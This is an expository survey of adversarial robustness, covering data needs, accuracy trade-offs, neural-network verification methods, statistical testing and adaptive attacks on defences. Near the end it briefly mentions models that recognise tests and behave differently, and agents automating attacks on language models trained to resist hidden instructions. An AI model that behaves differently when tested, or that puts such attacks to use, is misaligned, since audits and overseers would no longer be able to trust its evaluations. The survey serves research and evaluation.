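If a lack of robustness comes from too little training data, a larger network will not fix it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two classes of points scattered around opposite centres, with d features each. Each feature of a centre is typically about 1 in size, and the noise in each feature is of order d^(1/4), or about 5 for 784 features. A single feature is weak evidence of the class, but hundreds combined are strong enough that a linear classifier built from one training example is wrong at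 most 1% of the time.

Robustness at radius ε requires about ε²√d examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. At a fixed radius, quadrupling the number of features therefore doubles the number of examples needed. With too few examples, the best estimate of each feature of the centre is smaller than ε. An attacker can subtract that estimate from every input, which makes the two classes indistinguishable based on those examples alone, so no model of any size or depth can do much better than guessing. With enough examples, a linear classifier succeeds at this task.

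The type of data also matters, and for some data a single well-chosen non-linear step can improve robustness more than extra capacity. When every feature is either −1 or 1, a linear classifier needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate, and beyond a small radius it cannot be robust at all. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values needs only one example for any radius below 1, because rounding restores the original values. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar step greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

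Their CIFAR-10 results are consistent with a shortage of training data. An adversarially trained network classified almost all the training images correctly even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was 87% without an attack and only 47% under attack.

The extra examples may not need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proves that unlabelled data can close the gap in a simplified setting, and reports consistent gains on two image benchmarks. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), adding unlabelled CIFAR-10 images to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7%, over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled images. Using unlabelled data reduces the labelling needed for robust training, but the model must still be trained on the additional images.

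### Robustness can cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where even unlimited data would not help. One feature indicates the correct class 95% of the time. Many others each lean very slightly towards the correct class, and their average is right more than 99% of the time. With 784 weak features and noise of size 1, an average lean of 0.11 is enough to reach that accuracy. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.21, about twice the lean, can make all the weak features lean towards the wrong class but cannot reverse the strong feature, which has size 1.

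After the attack, an input whose strong feature is correct looks just like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is misleading. The classifier has to give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Inputs with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as those with a misleading one, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

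This limit applies to every classifier, deep or shallow. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy when training data were plentiful but could raise it when data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into clean error and boundary error. Boundary error counts inputs that the model labels correctly but that lie within ε of a different prediction. They use this split to design a training method that balances the two errors, but the split does not prove that reducing one must increase the other.

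In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply that real images differ from the data in Tsipras and colleagues' constructed task. In the benchmark datasets they examined, images from different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They blame the observed loss of accuracy on training methods that either fail to make networks smooth near the data or generalise poorly. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved generalisation.

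Even so, a robust classifier may exist without any practical way to learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can always learn a perfectly accurate linear classifier. It argues that there may still be no algorithm that can learn an accurate and robust classifier from the available data.

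## The case for proof, and how a verifier works

Advocates of formal verification point out that a test shows what a network does with one input, while a proof covers every input in a region. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 image can change by up to eight brightness steps in either direction, the region contains 17⁷⁸⁴ images, or more than 10⁹⁶⁴, and no test programme can cover a meaningful share of them. The network may still fail on some of the untested images, and an attacker looks for the failures that the tests missed.

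Attacks are better than random tests at finding such inputs, but they also miss some. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight. A small network still classified it correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts, but an exhaustive search found an image within the same radius of 0.1 that the network labelled a two.

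*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used an exact method to measure how often the PGD attack misses adversarial examples. On an MNIST network trained for a radius of 0.3, PGD caused errors on 22.70% of test images, while the exact figure was 25.79%. The gap was small at a radius of 0.1 (4.11% against 4.38%) but almost ten percentage points at 0.4 (39.22% against 48.98%). PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the allowed region. Later attacks are stronger and may miss fewer.

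A proof requires a property that can be stated mathematically. Bollig points out that nobody can do this for "the picture shows a dog", and that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. Robustness is easier to state, and so is a fairness requirement that sensitive features not affect a credit decision. For a ten-class classifier, a verifier can treat the true class's lead over each of the nine others as the single output of a slightly larger network, and check that the lowest value of each lead in the region is above zero.

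### Exact encoding

A very small network shows how the main methods differ. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x). The output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. The property to prove is that the output is at most 0.25.

An exact method searches for a violation, here an x in the allowed range with an output above 0.25. If none exists, the property holds. Most of the network consists of linear equations, which standard solvers handle quickly. The ReLU units are harder to handle because each can be either on or off.

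A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical search with arithmetic, can take each unit as an if-then-else statement. A mixed-integer solver instead uses a switch a that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with input z and output y, where z lies between known limits l and u, Tjeng and colleagues write

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a to 1 forces y to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces y to be 0. The example has two switches, so there are four cases. When both units are on, the output is x − x = 0, and when both are off, it is 0 − 0 = 0. The two mixed cases can occur only at x = 0, where the output is again 0. The output therefore never exceeds 0.25, which proves the property.

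With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of them by splitting a unit into cases only when necessary. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems that starts from trial values and repairs the constraints they break. Reluplex stores each unit's input and output separately and allows temporary mismatches between them. In the example, it might set the first unit's output to 0.3 to create a violation and then raise x to 0.3 to match. The second unit's output must then also rise to 0.3, which returns the network's output to 0. After five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex considers its on and off states separately, and each leads to a contradiction.

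Reluplex solved each of eight simple properties of two aircraft networks within 93 seconds. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three within the four-hour limit, and none of the four SMT solvers solved more than two. However, Tjeng and colleagues later made mixed-integer solving 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on small MNIST networks, largely by calculating tight limits l and u first. When they replaced each pair of limits with a symmetrical pair, −M and M, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds. Tight limits also show which units can't change state. In that network, an average of only 121 of the 4,804 units were unstable, meaning they were on for some allowed inputs and off for others. Only those units needed a switch.

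Even so, exact verification is NP-hard, which Katz and colleagues prove by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Each rule of the puzzle has the form "A or B or C". If 1 means true and 0 means false, 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) is 1 when the rule is satisfied and 0 otherwise. With n rules, the sum of these expressions can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that decides whether it can reach n also solves the puzzle. More units can restrict each input to 0 or 1, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero between 0 and 1 only at the two ends. All these units fit in one hidden layer, so exact verification is hard in the worst case even for a shallow network.

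### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives up exactness for speed. It carries a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every unit through the network, one layer at a time. Gowal and colleagues first convert the limits to a midpoint μ and a half-width r:

μ = (u + l)/2,  r = (u − l)/2

A layer with weights W and biases b then gives

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r,  l′ = μ′ − r′,  u′ = μ′ + r′

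where |W| is the weight table with its minus signs removed. A ReLU replaces l′ and u′ with max(0, l′) and max(0, u′). The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, each hidden unit receives a value between −1 and 1 and produces one between 0 and 1, so the midpoint and half-width of its output range are both 0.5. The output has weights 1 and −1, which give a midpoint of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and a half-width of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. IBP therefore bounds the output between −1 and 1, and the upper bound is too high to prove the property.

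The limits on each hidden unit are exact, and the error arises when the output layer combines them. An output of 1 would require the first unit to be at 1 and the second at 0, but both units depend on the same x and are always equal, which IBP doesn't record. In deeper networks, such errors can build up from layer to layer.

Gowal and colleagues remove one source of error by merging the last layer with the property. Suppose two class scores both equal the same hidden unit h, which lies between 0 and 1. Bounding each score separately allows them to differ by up to 1, but subtracting the weights first gives (1 − 1)h = 0. This does not help in the two-unit example, where the connection is in an earlier layer.

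### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves some of the connections between units by expressing the bounds as functions of the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a widely used version called CROWN. A unit that is always on or always off is already linear. For an unstable unit, with l below 0 and u above 0, CROWN places the ReLU between two straight lines:

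αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two limits, which are 0 at l and u at u. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1. The mixed-integer encoding gives the same upper line if its switch may take any value between 0 and 1.

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. An upper bound on the output needs the upper line for the first unit and, because of the minus sign, the lower line for the second:

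output ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − αx

The right-hand side reaches 1 at x = 1 when α = 0, and at x = −1 when α = 1. When α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.5, which is half the IBP bound but still not enough to prove the property.

In a network with many layers, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. At each unstable unit, the sign of its weight determines which line to use. The result is a linear function of the input, and its worst value within the radius can be calculated the same way as for a linear classifier. In 2018, CROWN could certify a radius for a network with over 10,000 units in about a minute on a single processor core.

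The choice of slope affects the result. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the same slope, which is the best choice in the example. CROWN allowed the slopes to differ and certified radii up to 26% larger. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient steps to search for good slopes, much as training does for weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. According to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026), the top two programs in the last two annual verification competitions are built on α-CROWN.

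No choice of slope reduces the bound below 0.5. At x = 0, the relaxation allows the first unit to be 0.5 and the second to be 0, because it treats them separately. A constraint on both units together, such as "the first is never greater than the second", would reduce the bound to 0. Finding such constraints for every group of units takes a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) calculates them for only a few selected units. With this method, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems on fully connected MNIST networks, with 17% less running time.

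### Branch and bound on graphics processors

Branch and bound combines these quick bounds with the case-splitting of exact methods. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as a tree that starts from the whole problem. The verifier computes a bound for each case and closes the case if the bound rules out a violation. If it finds an input that breaks the property, the search ends. Otherwise it chooses an unstable unit and splits the case in two, one with the unit on and one with it off.

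In the example, the first bound is 0.5, so the verifier splits on the sign of x. When x is at least 0, both units are on and their lines are exact, so the output is x − x = 0. When x is below 0, both units are off and the output is again 0, so a single split proves the property.

The same split is not enough for IBP. For x between 0 and 1, each unit still ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound on the output remains 1. IBP would need to divide this range of x into four pieces of width 0.25, each of which gives a bound of exactly 0.25.

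Splitting a unit deep inside a real network adds a condition on a combination of inputs, rather than neatly dividing the input range. Linear programming solvers can handle such conditions but are slow and run poorly on graphics processors (GPUs), while CROWN is fast but ignores them. If a verifier splits the example's two units separately, one of the resulting cases has the first unit on and the second off. No input fits this case, since x can't be both at least 0 and below 0. But CROWN still computes the output as x − 0 for x between −1 and 1, and gets a bound of 1. The verifier can't make further progress because there are no unstable units left to split.

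Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this by adding each condition to the bound with a multiplier β of at least 0. In the impossible case, the second unit is off, so x is below 0 and −βx cannot be negative. Adding it to the output therefore keeps the upper bound valid:

output ≤ x − βx

Setting β to 1 gives a bound of 0 and finishes the case. As with the slopes, every allowed value of β gives a valid bound, and a few gradient steps usually find a useful value. A GPU can process many cases at once.

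On one CIFAR-10 benchmark network, an older verifier based on linear programming examined about 1,000 cases per property, took 2,368 seconds on average, and exceeded the one-hour limit on 36% of properties. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per property but took 118 seconds on average and exceeded the limit on 3%. The two ran on different hardware, which accounts for part of the difference.

Branch and bound can also greatly change how robust a network appears. For an adversarially trained MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, CROWN alone certified 1% of 200 test images. With branch and bound, Wang and colleagues certified 70.5%, and attacks showed the true figure could not exceed 76.5%. Most of the images were therefore robust, but CROWN's bounds were too loose to prove it.

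The current verifier α,β-CROWN builds on this method. Its other components include extra constraints that tighten the bounds and a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Elsaleh and colleagues speed up a different verifier, Marabou, by reusing combinations of states already found to be impossible. If "first on, second off" is impossible for x between −1 and 1, it is also impossible between −0.5 and 0.5. This helps when an engineer checks the same network at several radii, and it made some tasks up to 1.9 times faster.

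### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Changing the limit on the example's output shows the difference. The first two properties below are true, and the third is false because the output is always 0.

| Method | Output at most 0.75 | Output at most 0.25 | Output at most −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
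| Testing 1,000 values of x | No violation found | No violation found | Refuted |
| IBP | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Linear relaxation | Proved | Unknown | Unknown |
| Exact encoding or branch and bound | Proved | Proved | Refuted |

IBP and linear relaxation are sound because their upper bounds are never below the true maximum. They are incomplete because a bound above the limit doesn't show whether the property is false or the bound is loose. Testing refutes the false property immediately, but treating "no violation found" as a proof would be unsound. Three more ReLU units could add a narrow spike of height 1 between two neighbouring test points without changing any of the 1,000 results.

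Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if its bounds account for the conditions from each split. The number of units is finite, and once every unit is fixed as on or off, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved exactly. In practice, even a complete verifier returns "unknown" if it reaches its time limit. But with more time it can settle more cases, whereas IBP returns the same bound however long it has.

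### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, was an early realistic test. Its developers had stored the recommended manoeuvres in a table of more than two gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

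The networks have five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Their five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the network advises the action with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, 300 in all, and about 13,000 parameters, a sixth as many as a one-hidden-layer MNIST network with 100 units.

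Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that this cannot rule out faults, because the inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the simulated points. They used Reluplex to check ten properties over whole ranges of inputs:

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 7.8 hours in total |
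| A network reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away | Proved for the one network checked | 50 hours |
| After "weak left" and with large vertical separation, a network repeats that advice or reports "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found in the one network checked | 11 hours |
| A network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large | No answer for the one network checked | Time limit reached |

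The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Simulation could not have supplied the proofs in the first two rows, however. In another case the property was at fault. Reluplex found that 35 networks violated a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

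The searches covered far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases. The 50-hour proof took 548,496 splits, with an average maximum of 50 units fixed at once. Fixing about 10% of the units often determined the rest. Proof time also depended heavily on the size of the region. At one input, proving local robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and four hours for a radius of 0.1.

ACAS Xu was still a competition benchmark in 2025. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the time limits for a benchmark's problems could total at most six hours, far less than the 50 hours Reluplex took on one property.

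### Proofs that another program can check

The theory behind Reluplex is sound, but the program that checked ACAS Xu used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. LeCates and Wu note that leading verifiers still use floating-point arithmetic, so the verifiers' guarantees hold only up to rounding error. A bug in a verifier could also produce a false proof.

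Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When verifiers disagree, the competition therefore counts a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. An answer that the property holds cannot be checked this way, so a proof-producing verifier records its reasoning in a form that a separate, much simpler program can follow. In 2017, Katz and colleagues listed such proofs as future work for Reluplex.

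The record, or certificate, contains the tree of splits and a short calculation for each finished case. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, a theorem called Farkas's lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of the constraints produces an obvious contradiction. The certificate stores those weights. In the two-unit example, call the units' outputs y₁ and y₂. When x is at least 0, the constraints on a violation are

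output = y₁ − y₂,  y₁ = x,  y₂ = x,  output > 0.25

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives output = 0, which contradicts the last constraint. When x is below 0, both units equal 0 and the same weights work. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every x, that the equations match each case and that the sums are correct. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. A checker could similarly confirm a bound from α,β-CROWN by recalculating it once, in exact arithmetic, from the slopes and multipliers that α,β-CROWN found.

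Finding a proof is as hard as before, but users no longer have to trust the large program that found it. However, the certificate can be large. For the 50-hour ACAS Xu property, a complete record of the search could contain about half a million finished cases, each with its own list of weights.

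## The case for testing and sampling, and what they can show

Advocates of testing argue that most users need to know how often a model fails, rather than a proof that it never does. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous car. Nobody is likely to train one that makes no mistakes, and a network large enough to do the job well is probably too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. A counterexample from a verifier confirms that the network makes mistakes, which the manufacturer already knew, but doesn't show how common they are.

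Testing requires only the ability to run the model. The same procedure works for a linear classifier and for a network with 100 layers, whatever functions the units compute, and the compute needed for each trial grows only in proportion to that needed to run the model once. Tests can also cover the whole system, including the camera, the software that crops the image and the rounding errors that many proofs ignore. Deep models are therefore almost as easy to test as shallow ones, although they are much harder to verify formally.

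Testing can mean either sampling or attack. Sampling draws inputs at random to estimate how often the model fails, while an attack searches for the input on which it does worst. A model can do very well under sampling and still do very badly under attack.

### What a run of clean trials shows

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that n independent random trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is tiny if p is large and n is in the thousands. A long clean run is therefore evidence that p is small. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a method from 1934, turns this into an exact limit. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the upper limit after n trials without a failure:

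p ≤ 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

At a confidence level of 1 − α, the upper limit is the failure rate at which a run with no failures would have a probability of α/2. The other half of α applies to the lower limit, which is zero when no trial fails. For 10,000 trials without a failure at 99% confidence, α/2 is 0.005 and the upper limit is about 0.053%, or one failure in 1,900 inputs.

The method also works when some trials fail. Three failures in 10,000 trials give an interval from about 0.003% to 0.11%. Low limits require many trials, because halving the limit takes about twice as many. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million takes about 5.3 million trials without a failure, and one in a billion takes about 5.3 billion.

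The formula does not include the number of layers or inputs, so a deep network needs no more trials than a shallow one. But it assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Ten thousand video frames from one sunny drive are not independent, and they are poor evidence about performance in fog. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it also breaks the assumption that tests match use. This matters because the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on audits before deployment as well as monitoring afterwards, as Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues note in *Loss of Oversight*.

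### Why random trials miss attacks

For the linear classifier with 784 weights of size 0.1 and a score of 5, random trials are very unlikely to find a failure that an attack finds immediately. At a radius of 0.1, the worst change lowers the score by 7.84, which flips the prediction.

If each pixel instead changes by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, each change has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3, or about 0.058. The standard deviation of the score is then √784 × 0.1 × 0.058, or about 0.16. A flip requires the score to fall by 5, which is 31 standard deviations. The chance of that is less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰, so no feasible number of random trials would find a failure.

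After 10,000 trials without a failure, a tester could correctly report a failure rate below 0.053% under this noise, although an attacker could still flip the prediction every time.

Random testing is relevant for ordinary sensor noise. It is almost worthless against an attacker unless a method links the random failure rate to the worst case. Randomised smoothing does this by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

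### Why an attack that fails proves little

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because attacks can miss adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the designers of a defence have to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does.

They examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. All nine came without proofs and claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the network's weights. Such an attacker usually follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the error. Seven of the defences appeared robust largely because their gradients were misleading or unusable, which could happen in several ways:

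- The defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. The attack runs the real step forwards, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- The defence changes the input or the network at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
- The defence feeds its output back through a network many times, which amounts to a very deep computation. The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous, and the attack rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the loop.

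With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. Tested without added adversarial training, four of the defences fell to 0% accuracy, two to 5% and 9%, and the last to 55%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, had usable gradients and kept 47% accuracy.

Vanishing gradients are a particular problem when comparing models of different depths. If the gradient shrinks as it passes through a deep network, the network can appear more robust than a shallow one only because the attack is less effective on it.

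Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack may be failing for the wrong reason:

- A single-step attack beats a many-step one.
- An attack without access to the gradient beats one that uses it.
- Some inputs survive even when the attack may change them without limit.
- A much larger radius does not increase the success rate.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.

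Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a test was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases of misleading gradients, so a weak defence can pass the checklist.

By 2020, nearly all new defences had faced adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for one particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from major conferences and defeated all of them using only existing techniques. This shows that an adaptive test by a defence's own designers is weak evidence of robustness. It does not establish what share of all published defences would fail, because the team chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies.

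One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which outputs are kept, so the scores jump and the gradient at one point does not show how they change nearby. The defence's designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by estimating an average gradient from 20,000 random changes to the input. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, which meant the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

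Another defence adds noise to an input and rejects the input if the scores change abnormally. It had a reported detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues built adversarial examples whose scores, with and without noise, matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none of them. In a third defence, the last step calculated log(exp(y)), which is mathematically equal to y but produces unstable gradients on a computer. Removing that step was enough to break the defence.

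Even an attack aimed at the right part of a defence can be too weak. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests a detector that protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Accuracy was 39.6% under an attack designed only to cause errors and 27.2% under one also designed to avoid the detector. Making avoidance count ten times as much in the second attack raised accuracy to 34.7%, because the attack then gave too little weight to causing errors. A tester who tried only this last setting would have overestimated accuracy under attack by 7.5 percentage points. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), fixed attacks have similarly exaggerated the strength of defences meant to stop people from reconstructing a model's training data.

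AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded nobody could do. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) give an agent the description and code of a defence and ask it to produce adversarial examples. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from research projects and 24 that experts had simplified for teaching. In the conference version, the strongest group of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed earlier automated methods. Against one model trained to resist hidden instructions, the new attacks succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for earlier methods. As such tools improve, defences that survived older tests need testing again.

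### What AutoAttack standardised

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to remove the choices that let a tester run a weak attack by mistake. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. The last column of the table gives each attack's largest overestimate of a model's accuracy, compared with the most successful of the four.

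| Attack | How it searches | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Follows the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training error | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Follows the gradient of a rescaled error towards each of nine rival classes | 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 70 points |

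The two APGD attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the radius and check progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the error, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best point so far.

The rescaled error solves a problem with the size of the scores. Suppose the true class scores 10 and its two rivals score 6 and 2. The usual conversion to probabilities gives the true class 98.2%, and the cross-entropy gradient depends on the remaining 1.8%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no prediction, but the remainder becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient disappears and the attack stops working. Croce and Hein instead use the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another name for the scores:

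DLR = −(z_true − z_rival) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_rival is the highest score among the incorrect classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For scores of 10, 6 and 2, the ratio is −4/8 = −0.5, and multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change it. The ratio is positive when the model misclassifies the input.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that do not use randomness. For all but one, the measured robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of those. One CIFAR-10 model fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, and one MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, the originally reported accuracy was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's result, but the original attack needed far more computation. The models with the highest robust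 accuracy used variants of adversarial training.

Attacks and proofs together can also narrow the range for a model's robust accuracy. The most robust MNIST model in the comparison had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a verifier had already proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points.

Testing with PGD alone remains common and still gives higher accuracy figures than AutoAttack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), eleven of the robust ImageNet classifiers had accuracy 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD.

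Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. One of the eleven beat another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but lost to it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. Such differences are also as large as some reported improvements. Nayal and colleagues' skipping method, for example, gained 2.7 points under 20-step PGD, which is too little to establish an improvement without a test under a stronger attack.

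Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the strongest possible attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, add that a high score can result from either a strong defence or a weak attack. They run a large pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each input, and keep the best result. They use these results to plot accuracy against radius, the size of the change allowed. They then score other combinations of attacks from 0% to 100% by how closely the resulting curves match this one.

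On 13 models that were not used to design the new attack combinations, the strongest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 under the ℓ∞ norm, on 12 under a second norm and on all 13 under a third. The improvement under ℓ∞ was small. AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7%, and the new combination scored between 99.1% and 99.9%. AutoAttack is therefore close to the strongest known attacks for that norm, although nobody knows how far those attacks are from the true worst case.

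The choice of radius may matter more. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the usual radius, all ten of their ImageNet models changed rank by at least two places under ℓ∞. A comparison of deep and shallow models at one radius may also not hold at another.

AutoAttack is also a poor way to compare models that were not trained for robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that it reduces nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy, which leaves little room for differences between them. A weaker attack may distinguish them better.

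### Estimating rare failures

Plain sampling is impractical when failures are very rare. If one input in a trillion fails, a tester needs about a trillion trials to expect a single failure. Webb and colleagues adapt multi-level splitting, a method from the 1950s that replaces one rare event with a series of common ones.

They define a number s for each input, which measures how close the model is to failing. In a classifier, s is the highest rival's score minus the score of the originally predicted class, so the model fails when s reaches zero. The method then works as follows:

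1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the allowed region and calculate s for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
4. Set a higher level and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares that survived at each level:

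P(failure) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K

If 10% survive at each of 11 levels and 40% of the last group fail, the estimate is 0.1¹¹ × 0.4, or 4 in a trillion. With 1,000 steps per copy, this takes roughly 100 million runs of the network, thousands of times fewer than plain sampling would need.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of the 500 properties specified for it could fail. Ten billion plain samples found no failure for eight of the 172, while splitting found failures for all of them. A typical estimate took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328 properties. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with 40 layers and about 2 million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

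The estimates can reveal changes that a yes-or-no answer would miss. Webb and colleagues estimated the robustness of an MNIST network during certified training for a radius of 0.1. Robustness at 0.2 improved, but robustness at 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the data. The verification method they compared against ran out of memory at both larger radii.

The method relies on s rising gradually towards a failure. It may miss a narrow spike of errors in an otherwise safe region, because s does not rise around the spike to guide the search. The small random steps also have to spread the copies properly over the region above each level, which they do only approximately. As with plain sampling, the result depends on the input distribution the tester chose.

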